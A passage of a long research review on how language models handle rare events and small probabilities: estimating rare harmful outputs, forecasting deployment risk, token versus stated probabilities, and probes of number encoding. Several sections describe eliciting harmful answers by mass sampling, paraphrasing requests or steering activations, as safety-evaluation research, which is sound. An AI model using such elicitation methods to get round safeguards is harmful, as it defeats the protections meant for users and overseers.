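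Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD on average, and QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference, which was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. ITGIS was best for the one-layer model, with an average loss of 1.37. MHIS was best for the two- and four-layer models, with average losses of 1.65 and 1.48, though it used 50% more model runs to cover the start of its random walk. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which would favor MHIS. When they scored the four-layer model by squared error in the logarithm of the rate, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about 5 and the constant estimate by a factor of about 14.

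Losses varied widely between input distributions, which the averages don't show. In the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the "A for American" pattern but 2.19 on Spanish words, where both ITGIS and QLD did better. The rates also depend on the assumed distribution. In the "!!!" example, doubling the frequency of "!" would multiply the rate by eight without any change to the model. Wu and Hilton's estimates therefore apply only to their random inputs, and real users' prompts could give very different rates.

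### Multilevel splitting and the treatment of zeros

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the fitted adjustment uses the rates that the methods are supposed to estimate. Someone assessing a real system would not have them. They therefore scored the unadjusted estimates on the same models and distributions, using a new measure called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. In its basic form, it is

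r^(α−2) × ∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from r to s.

The factor in front keeps the loss for a given ratio error about the same at every rate. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high, and larger values of α penalize underestimates more. Setting α to 2 and ε to zero gives the Itakura–Saito loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

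Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new activation-based method, GA-AMLS, which uses multilevel splitting. This technique breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Here, the score of a hidden state is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. If L_1, L_2 and so on are rising thresholds that end at zero, then

Pr(score ≥ 0) = Pr(score ≥ L_1) × Pr(score ≥ L_2 | score ≥ L_1) × …

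The method starts with 2,000 hidden states from ordinary inputs. It sets the first threshold so that about 40% of them pass, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies around at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy below the threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold. Since 0.4^23 is about 7 × 10^-10, around 23 rounds are enough to reach a rate of one in a billion.

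The table shows average losses for the four-layer model. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, adjusted estimates | Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | Parulekar and Liu, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, importance sampling drops from first place to last, largely because it often finds no triggering input and so estimates zero. With α at 1.5 and Parulekar and Liu's choice of ε, the penalty is about 3 for a tenfold error and about 330 for an estimate of zero when the true rate is 10^-7. A larger ε would greatly reduce the penalty for zeros. The first column measures how informative the estimates are after calibration, while the other two measure the accuracy of the raw estimates, which are all that someone without reference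 rates has.

QLD overtakes GA-AMLS when underestimates are penalized more heavily, because QLD tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that QLD might therefore be the better choice for a cautious safety audit. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster. Part of its improvement over Wu and Hilton's results comes from Parulekar and Liu fixing a bug in the original code.

The advantage of GA-AMLS is less certain than it appears in the table. The two methods were nearly tied on the two-layer model at α = 1.5. At a true rate of 10^-9, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the reference rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5.

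GA-AMLS also depends on an assumption about how often extreme hidden states occur. Parulekar and Liu usually used a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. On 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when they used a bell curve, compared with 8% when they used the heavier-tailed distribution. The method may also reach hidden states that no real text could produce.

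### Whole answers

Most harmful or strange outputs are longer than one token, and chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Several 2026 papers therefore fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's answer has a given property.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026) studied a model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They measured how often it continued one story opening with text that was very hard to read, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. Their method repeatedly cuts a continuation at some point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favors unusual readability scores. They varied the strength of this bias, then combined the samples and weighted them to recover the model's original distribution.

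Dorman and colleagues generated about 400 million tokens with each approach, and their method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. It also revealed a strange failure in which the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times and assigned the resulting text a high probability. Doubling the run length changed some estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly their full size, so the researchers trust those estimates only to about the right order of magnitude.

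*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B. It first shows that one answer per prompt is not enough. The model complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the top token, but sampling 10,000 answers to each request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

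To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers with fewer samples, one study altered the model's internal activity to make those answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 10^-4. Rewording a request could greatly change the rate. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 28%. The lower figure is hard to verify because a direct check with 10,000 samples would almost certainly find no harmful answers.

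Researchers can also keep the original model and use more of the sampling budget on promising partial answers. The ideal guide for choosing them would be each partial answer's chance of ending in the rare output. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that before the first token, this chance is the rate researchers are trying to measure. Any practical guide therefore has to be an approximation.

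*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's hidden states to guide sampling. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group similar ones. It gives each group about the same number of copies, so that unusual groups are sampled more, and adjusts the copies' weights to preserve each group's total probability. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers with the rare property. This estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but poor groupings make it less precise.

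In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story at a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, direct sampling would estimate the rate as zero about 84% of the time. The best version of the new method returned zero in only 2.9% of runs, but a single run was still unreliable because the estimates had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. Direct sampling could match that precision with only about twice as many samples.

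### From small tests to large deployments

A company that has tested a model on only 1,000 prompts may want to know how badly the model will behave on the worst of 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a certain behavior. The paper uses the largest elicitation probabilities in a test to forecast the largest ones in a deployment.

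Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the score exceeded by one prompt in n often rises linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a p above 10^-4. Between these two levels, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, one prompt in 10,000 has a p above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a p above about 1.7%. A test in which no prompt exceeded 0.1% can therefore be evidence of a much larger risk in deployment.

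Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which leaves out other wordings of the same information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

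These forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas popular chatbots receive billions of prompts a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens when users change their prompts in response to the model, as people trying to get around its safeguards often do.

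## Why the probability of a word differs from the probability of an event

Suppose the plant also has an older pump, which fails to start twice in every 100 attempts. When a user asks a model whether this pump will fail next time, the model gives "No" 99.99% of the weight and "Yes" 0.01%. When the user asks for the chance of failure, the same model writes "2%". The 0.01% and the 2% differ by a factor of 200, but neither has to be wrong. "No" is the best guess because it is correct 98 times in 100, and 2% is the pump's actual failure rate.

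The model might also give "Yes" a probability of 0.01% for the newer pump, which does fail once in 10,000 attempts. The token probability would then match the newer pump's failure rate but be 200 times too low for the other pump. One match is therefore weak evidence that a model's token probabilities are estimates of risk.

### Synonyms and things people don't write down

A token probability applies to one wording, so the probability of an answer is split among variants such as "Yes", "yes", "It will fail" and "Probably". Researchers can add up the obvious variants, but Wagner and Abend point out that it is unclear how to count some answers. They ask how much of the probability of "probably heads" should count towards heads.

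Wordings left out of the count matter most for rare answers. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, measured how much probability ten open-weight models gave to continuations outside a list of expected answers. For dice rolls the average was 2% or less. For medical questions it reached 25% in one Mistral model, which often put the diagnosis in bold type. An uncounted 2% hardly affects a comparison between the faces of a die, which have about 17% each. But it is 200 times as large as a probability of 0.01%, so most of a rare answer's probability could be in uncounted wordings.

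People also don't write about things in proportion to how common they are. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the color of a yellow one. Similarly, a pump failure produces an incident report, while thousands of normal starts may produce no text. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly could therefore give rare events too much probability. It could also reproduce common mistakes. If a tenth of people say that the Earth is flat, a model that copies how often people express each view will say so a tenth of the time.

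### Training for the best answer

Suppose an event has probability p and a model gives "Yes" probability q. If the training text reported outcomes as often as they happened, the average pretraining loss would be

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This is lowest when q equals p. Now suppose that developers use reinforcement learning and give the model one point for each correct answer. Its expected reward is

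pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If p is below one half, lowering q always increases the reward, so the best value of q is zero. For the old pump, a model that says "Yes" 2% of the time averages 0.961 points per question, while one that never says "Yes" averages 0.98.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that version, the best value of q satisfies

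ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) − (1 − 2p)/β

where q₀ is the probability that the earlier version gave to "Yes". Suppose the earlier version gave "Yes" exactly 2% for the old pump. With a β of 0.18, the best q is about 0.01%, as in the example. With a β of 0.1, it is about one in 720,000. The token probability can thus change more than seventyfold because of a training setting that has nothing to do with pumps.

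Real training is more complicated than this formula, but two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward naturally makes a model settle on one outcome, even when several are valid. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves for a simplified setting that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its probability before training. A correct answer that starts at 10% therefore gains 100 times as much as one that starts at 0.1%.

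This sharpening also affects requests that have no best answer, such as a request for a random digit. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tried to correct it with prompts that told models how they had behaved, for example that the model had chosen the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. In a review of this research, *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that the collapse onto one answer gets worse at every stage of post-training, although the models can describe the requested distribution correctly.

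### Marbles and diagnoses

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested whether token probabilities follow the numbers in a prompt. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to supply the color drawn. The chance of drawing red is 99/197, or just over 50%, and the chance of drawing blue is just under 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%, leaving at most 0.3% for "blue".

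The researchers tested 12 models on 165,000 problems about colors and smaller sets about other random events. Base models gave the two color words a combined probability of only 30% to 54%, because the sentence could continue in many other ways. Instruction tuning raised this total, to nearly 100% in several models, but also concentrated the probability on one color. The entropy of the choice between colors fell by 0.5 bits on average, which is half the entropy of a fair coin toss. A simple rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous color was better calibrated than any of the models.

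Training for the best answer can explain why GPT-4o favored red, which is the better guess by one marble. But Lovering and colleagues had asked the chat models to match their output probabilities to the numbers, so GPT-4o was not following the prompt when it made "red" almost certain. Some models also made poor guesses. GPT-4o-mini favored purple in all 100 problems when purple came before white in the prompt, whatever the counts, but nearly always favored the more numerous color when white came first.

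Kensho's follow-up, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), gave 10,000 new problems to each of several later models. GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favored the first color listed. Kensho could obtain logprobs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off, and most other recent OpenAI models did not provide them.

Mondal and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about probabilities with their continuations of a text based on the same information. They gave Llama-3.3-70B figures on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff in surgical wards and elsewhere. For Sam, a worker whose ward the prompt does not mention, these figures imply a 14.6% chance of burnout, 10.5% of anxiety and 5.4% of depression. When the model had to choose Sam's chance of anxiety from five options, it assigned a probability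 of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. The researchers then supplied the start of a reply, which stopped just before naming the condition Sam was most likely to have. The model assigned 99.08% to "anxiety" and less than 1% to "burnout" and "depression" combined.

A model that always made the best guess would also have put nearly all the probability on one condition, but it would have chosen burnout. The low token probability for "burnout" therefore can't be explained by the model making its best guess instead of estimating how likely each condition was. The other models also usually answered the multiple-choice questions correctly but rarely favored the most likely diagnosis when completing the text. However, choosing 11% from a list is easier than producing the number unaided, so the experiment provides little evidence about how accurate the models' own written estimates would be.

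Token probabilities came closer to real frequencies in a simpler case. When a text described a single roll of a fair die, Llama-3.3-70B gave each face a probability of nearly one in six. But when the text first mentioned the result of an earlier roll, which has no effect on the next one, the probabilities were badly distorted.

### The case for writing the probability out

Wagner and Abend argue that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to write it instead of inferring it from logprobs. They consider a speaker predicting an outcome that nobody has seen yet. Except by coincidence, the speaker's chance of saying "Yes" will match the event's probability only if the speaker's belief about that probability is correct and the speaker picks answers at random in proportion to that belief. Picking answers this way conflicts with aiming for accuracy, but it is unnecessary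 if the question asks for the probability itself.

Wagner and Abend therefore regard much of what other researchers call overconfidence as a category error. A model that gives "No" a probability of 99.99% and is right 98% of the time would be rated overconfident on a standard calibration test. They argue that the 99.99% describes which answer the model should give, not how often that answer is right. They also see better prospects for improving written probabilities than logprobs, because ordinary post-training can reward accurate written probabilities, while removing a bias from logprobs would require changing the training data or the loss.

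Their argument depends on the model having an accurate belief to report. Wagner and Abend accept that written probabilities are often poorly calibrated, although they cite earlier work in which written probabilities did better than estimates based on logprobs. They also make an exception for models specially trained to estimate probabilities. If developers train the "Yes" and "No" tokens on recorded outcomes using the −ln loss, the first formula above applies, and the probability of "Yes" should move towards the event's true frequency.

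### Why medical studies often prefer token probabilities

Several studies of medical questions recommend the opposite of what Wagner and Abend propose. *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that a model wrote for its answer with the probability of the answer token. The study tested six large open-weight models and smaller versions on questions with two possible answers.

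The main measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 50% is no better than random ordering, and 100% means that every positive case ranks above every negative one. The token probabilities had a higher AUROC than the written ones in almost every comparison, partly because models usually wrote multiples of ten percent, so many cases tied. The difference was generally larger for small models.

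Gu and colleagues also varied how often option A was correct and measured the effect with the AUPRC, which depends heavily on whether the few positive cases rank near the top. For most models, the advantage of token probabilities grew as correct A's became rarer. The questions came from medical exams and notes on patients' social circumstances, so the scores mostly measure how well a model ranks answers by correctness. They are not direct evidence of how well it ranks patients by risk.

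Studies of other questions have found a similar advantage for token probabilities. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024), token probabilities correctly separated Llama 2's right and wrong answers 73% of the time, compared with 45% when the model said "certain" or "uncertain". But they needed a cutoff chosen on similar questions, and the best cutoff varied greatly between datasets. Bentegeac and colleagues (2025) also suggest using token probabilities to gauge a model's uncertainty about medical questions. According to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidence performed worse under proper evaluation, while token logprobs remained stable. However, the probabilities of the digits in a stated number contained useful extra information.

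*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cited Gu and colleagues' result when choosing token probabilities to predict deaths among intensive-care patients. A test on 3,228 patients showed the same problem with ties. Without reasoning, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote only 55 different risk estimates, seven of which covered 75% of the patients, while its token probabilities took 1,375 different values.

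This advantage disappeared when gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering. The model then gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die. The answer token then mostly repeated the verdict, so its probability gave little information about the patient's risk.

When testing reasoning models without further training, Jang and colleagues therefore used the stated probability. They could also have sampled many yes-or-no answers and counted how often the model predicted death, but this ranked patients better than the stated probability only with about 30 samples per patient. With 30 samples, the lowest estimate above zero is one in 30, or 3.3%, so this method can't distinguish small risks.

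Their own system writes the evidence for death and the evidence for survival separately, then goes straight to the answer token without stating a verdict first. They trained the answer token on recorded outcomes, and Wagner and Abend allow an exception for this kind of special training. The system's average calibration error was 83% lower than that of the strongest earlier method based on a language model.

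Other results with real patients were much worse. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open-weight models the test results and vital signs of 660 hospital patients and had them estimate the chances of sepsis, an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Neither token probabilities nor stated probabilities ranked patients better than chance, with average AUROCs of 49.9% and 50.9%. A standard statistical classifier trained on the same records did better, and so did one trained on the language models' internal activity.

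Gao and colleagues' token probabilities always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. If the models gave a similar figure for a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, it would be about 330 times too high. The stated probabilities were unstable. Llama 3's calibration error for heart failure, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77 to 0.01 when the researchers added each patient's sex to the description. Since the rankings of patients by risk were close to chance on average, the low error may only mean that the model began to write about 11% for most patients.

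### Ranking and size

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate the size of the estimates from their order. Wagner and Abend are concerned with size, specifically whether a token probability of 0.01% means a one-in-10,000 chance. Gu and colleagues tested whether cases with higher token probabilities are more often positive, which is a question about order. Their AUROC depends only on order, so dividing every token probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though every risk estimate would be 100 times smaller.

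The table gives an invented example of three patients who might react badly to a drug.

| Patient | Actual risk | Token probability of "Yes" | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 0.05% | 1% |

The token probabilities rank the patients correctly but are 20 to 100 times too low. The stated probabilities are right for B and C but ten times too high for A, and they don't distinguish A from B. A hospital that can monitor only two of the patients should therefore use the token probabilities, while a doctor weighing the drug's benefits against its risks would do better with the stated ones.

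The penalty formula suggests how training can distort the sizes of small probabilities but preserve their order. It subtracts (1 − 2p)/β from each log-odds, which is close to 1/β for rare events, so all small token probabilities shrink by nearly the same factor. In this idealized case, someone with enough recorded outcomes could estimate the factor and correct for it. The results after reasoning suggest that real models can lose the order as well, since when probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, there is little difference left to rank them by.

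In Jang and colleagues' results, one model's risk estimates ranked patients usefully but were very inaccurate as probabilities. They had Qwen3-14B reason ten times about each patient and used the fraction of answers that predicted death as the risk. The AUROC was 69%, well above chance, but the estimates differed from the actual death rates by an average of 58 percentage points, in a dataset where only 13% of the patients died.

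### Tests below one percent

Most of these experiments did not involve rare events, although some token probabilities, such as those for "blue" and "burnout", fell below one percent. In Lovering and colleagues' bags, the less common color always made up at least about 9% of the marbles. The conditions that Gao and colleagues studied affected 11% to 43% of patients, and the outcomes in Jang and colleagues' datasets occurred in 4% to 18%.

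Toney-Wails and Wails came closest to a direct comparison of word and event probabilities below one percent. They asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to pick a month and day, for which the reference rate is 0.27%, and recorded the probability of each model's answer. GPT-4.1 assigned its chosen dates an average probability of 36%, or 2.8% when the prompt specified a random choice. The DeepSeek model assigned its choices about 60% with either prompt. Even the lowest of these figures was about ten times the reference rate. If one date has 60%, the others share 40%, an average of about 0.11% each, so most of them fall below the reference rate.

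In another test, models named the country hit by a dart thrown at a map. The reference rate was 0.40%, which assumes all countries are equally likely, while the models' average probabilities for their chosen countries ranged from 19% to 78%. This reference rate is less reliable because a real dart would hit large countries more often.

In separate conversations, both models described the correct distributions for such random choices. This suggests the models could have stated a small probability accurately while giving the chosen token a much larger one. However, Toney-Wails and Wails did not collect a stated probability for each prompt, and none of the other studies compared both stated and token probabilities with a known rate below one percent. A direct test would need events with reliable rates of, say, 0.5%, 0.05% and 0.005%. For each event, researchers would record the token probability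 of "Yes" and, in a separate conversation, the probability the model states. They could then calculate the ratio error of each number and separately check which one ranks the events correctly.

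## What a model's internal activity shows about small magnitudes

Suppose a model writes "0.1%" as the chance of failure per start for two pumps, one that fails once in 1,000 starts and another that fails once in 100,000. The hidden states the model computes while reading each description could still distinguish the two pumps.

A model given a manual containing "0.001%" may encode the size of that numeral. A model given only a description of the pump may encode a belief, meaning an internal estimate of how likely the pump is to fail. A model could encode the numeral's size perfectly and still have no useful estimate of the pump's reliability. Whether it encodes the numeral's size or a belief, a model may not use that information in its answer.

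### How a linear probe works

Researchers look for such information with probes. To build a linear probe for the size of numbers, they run a model on many texts that contain a number x and record the hidden state h at the number's last token. They then choose a list of weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b ≈ log₂(x)

with the smallest possible squared error, usually adding a penalty for large weights. The language model itself stays unchanged. On this logarithmic scale, 0.1% and 0.001% are 6.6 units apart, the same distance as between 1,000 and 10.

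The probe then has to predict numbers that were not in its training set, because a hidden state with 4,096 entries gives it enough freedom to fit a small set of examples perfectly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted a probe to 26 numbers and got a perfect match at every layer, so the fit could not show which layers encoded size best.

If a probe succeeds on new examples, a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries tracks the quantity, but the rest of the model may not use that sum. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answer changes. A probe can also fail even though the model encodes the quantity, because the encoding may take a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

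### Numbers in two notations

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They trained probes on seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, a single probe for both scientific and decimal notation achieved an R² above 0.998 on new questions, so it accounted for almost all the variation in the numbers' logarithms. Half of its estimates were within 2.3% of the true value.

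The near-perfect fit depended on the questions all having the same form. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. When Yuchi and colleagues trained and tested a probe on numbers from scientific papers, its R² was 0.51. Half of these estimates were within about 19% of the true value, but the low R² means that some of the others were far off. The researchers suggest that numbers play many roles in papers, and that a model may store them in different parts of the hidden state.

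A second kind of probe predicted which of the two numbers in a question was larger with 94% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, while the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public, answered 94% correctly. All the models could compare two numbers written in the same notation.

The probes outperformed the models' answers partly because they were trained on 8,000 questions, while the models saw only one worked example. Llama-2-7B chose whichever position had held the correct answer in that example. Fine-tuning the seven models on the same kind of question raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and also training them to make the probe more accurate raised it to 95%. The information was therefore present in the models before they could use it in their answers, and fairly brief training enabled them to do so.

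The size probe was too noisy to reliably compare numbers that differed by less than a factor of two. If it worked equally well on small numbers, it could separate 0.1% from 0.001%, but all the synthetic numbers were at least 10. The numbers from scientific papers could have included values below 0.01, since the search allowed negative exponents, but Yuchi and colleagues do not report results for small values separately.

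### Linear, logarithmic or digit by digit

Researchers disagree about how models encode numbers, and the answer matters for small probabilities. An evenly spaced code would put all probabilities below 1% in a hundredth of the range from 0 to 1. A logarithmic code would put 0.1% as far from 0.01% as 10% is from 1%. With a digit-by-digit code, a mistake about a single zero in "0.001" could change the value tenfold.

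In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested whole numbers with 2 to 10 digits. Their probes predicted the logarithm of each number, so "linearly" means that a weighted sum of the model's activations recovers the logarithm, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. The probes were only roughly accurate, with fewer than half of their estimates within 1% of the true value.

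AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, instead looked for the direction along which the hidden states varied most, and measured how the gaps between successive powers of ten changed along that direction. The gaps would grow tenfold at each step if the spacing were linear, and stay equal if it were logarithmic. In six models, each gap was between 0.54 and 1.33 times the last, which is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. But in Llama-3.1-8B this direction barely kept the numbers in order, and a second method that used the numbers' values as targets did not show consistent compression.

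The idea that models represent numbers digit by digit comes from the mistakes they make. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate probe for each digit, with the ten digits arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time, whereas a single circular probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

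Cacioli argues that much of the disagreement comes from the methods. In the two main models tested, Llama and Mistral, logarithmic spacing described the distances between hidden states better than even spacing did at all 16 of the later layers. A smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges, so linear probes can succeed on it too. The logarithm of a number accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, and the number of digits accounted for 8% to 15%.

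This reconciles the linear and logarithmic results better than it does the digit-by-digit ones. Cacioli measured the effect of a number's digit count, while Levy and Geva's probes recover the digits themselves. Most of Cacioli's numbers above 10 were also round, such as 300 or 700, so they provide little evidence about how models encode the later digits.

None of these four studies tested a number between 0 and 1. Levy and Geva expect their digit code to extend to fractions but leave that to future work. It is therefore unknown whether models encode "0.1%" and "0.001%" as precisely as they encode 1,000 and 10. Researchers could test this directly by training a probe on percentages from 10% down to 0.0001%, then trying it on the same values written as decimals and as "1 in N".

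### When a model uses the encoded size

Some of the encoded information affects answers. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction while the model solved addition problems, and at the most responsive layers it gave a larger sum 73% of the time. When Levy and Geva edited the encoding of a single digit, the model's output changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a linear direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

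Other copies of the same information seem to have little or no effect. Zhu and colleagues could recover a number from the hidden states of many later words in the question, but changing those states barely affected the sum. In Cacioli's experiments on Llama, edits along the size direction at an early layer changed the model's choices about four times as much as edits in random directions. At a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. These edits followed a single direction, so the later layers could still be using size information in another form.

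Accurate encoding also did not guarantee correct comparisons. Cacioli's Mistral model had the same logarithmic pattern as Llama but scored 50% on questions as simple as whether 47 or 83 is larger, because it kept choosing the answer in the same position. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances in mixed units. Their hidden states for equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were far apart. The same problem could affect "0.1%" and "1 in 1,000", although Cacioli did not test probabilities.

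### Probing a forecaster's uncertainty

The experiments so far gave the model a number to read. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for uncertainty that the model had to work out. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events. A typical question is which court will hold a musician's first hearing. The model reads news articles, reasons, names a court and states the probability that its answer is correct.

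The researchers trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the answer would be correct. Each probe outputs the log-odds of a correct answer, and training minimizes the −ln loss. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The table gives the expected calibration error on questions not used in training, where lower is better.

| Model | Stated probability | Probe |
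|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from recorded outcomes, while the stated probabilities were not corrected using outcomes. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe and the stated probability were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 76%. Adjusting the stated probabilities might therefore achieve much of the improvement, for example by lowering 93% to 70%, the share of answers stated at 93% that were correct. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one model's stated probabilities, after such an adjustment, had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143).

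Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is more a failure to report what it knows than a lack of self-knowledge, but the results do not fully support this. A probe trained on outcomes learns to combine whatever features of the hidden state predict a correct answer, including features the model itself may never combine into an estimate. A calibrated probe therefore shows that the hidden states contain evidence about whether the answer is correct, but the model may not hold a calibrated belief.

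The study provides almost no information about probabilities below one percent. Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities were already nearly calibrated below 50%, but the reliability plot put everything from 0 to 10% in one bin. The probes also estimate the probability that the model's answer is correct, not the probability of a rare event. If a model says a backup pump will start, and the pump has a 0.01% chance of failing, a perfect probe would output 99.99%, which would fall in the top bin.

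A probe for rare events would also need a very large training set. For a pump like this one, it would take about a million starts to get 100 failures. Without that much data, a probe could still output 0.01%, but nobody would know whether that figure was accurate.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether a probe's estimate moved with the model's stated probability when they removed real articles from the prompt or inserted false ones. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. When removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points, the written reasoning showed no corresponding change 23% of the time, although the probe's estimate usually still moved in the right direction. These results suggest that the internal signal and the answer are related, but changing the prompt could have affected each separately. The researchers did not edit the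 hidden states to see whether the stated probability followed. Their five-point threshold would also miss a change from 1% to 0.01%.

### Small probabilities in gambles

Gambles test whether a model uses a small probability that the prompt supplies. Economists often describe such choices with prospect theory, in which a person treats a probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

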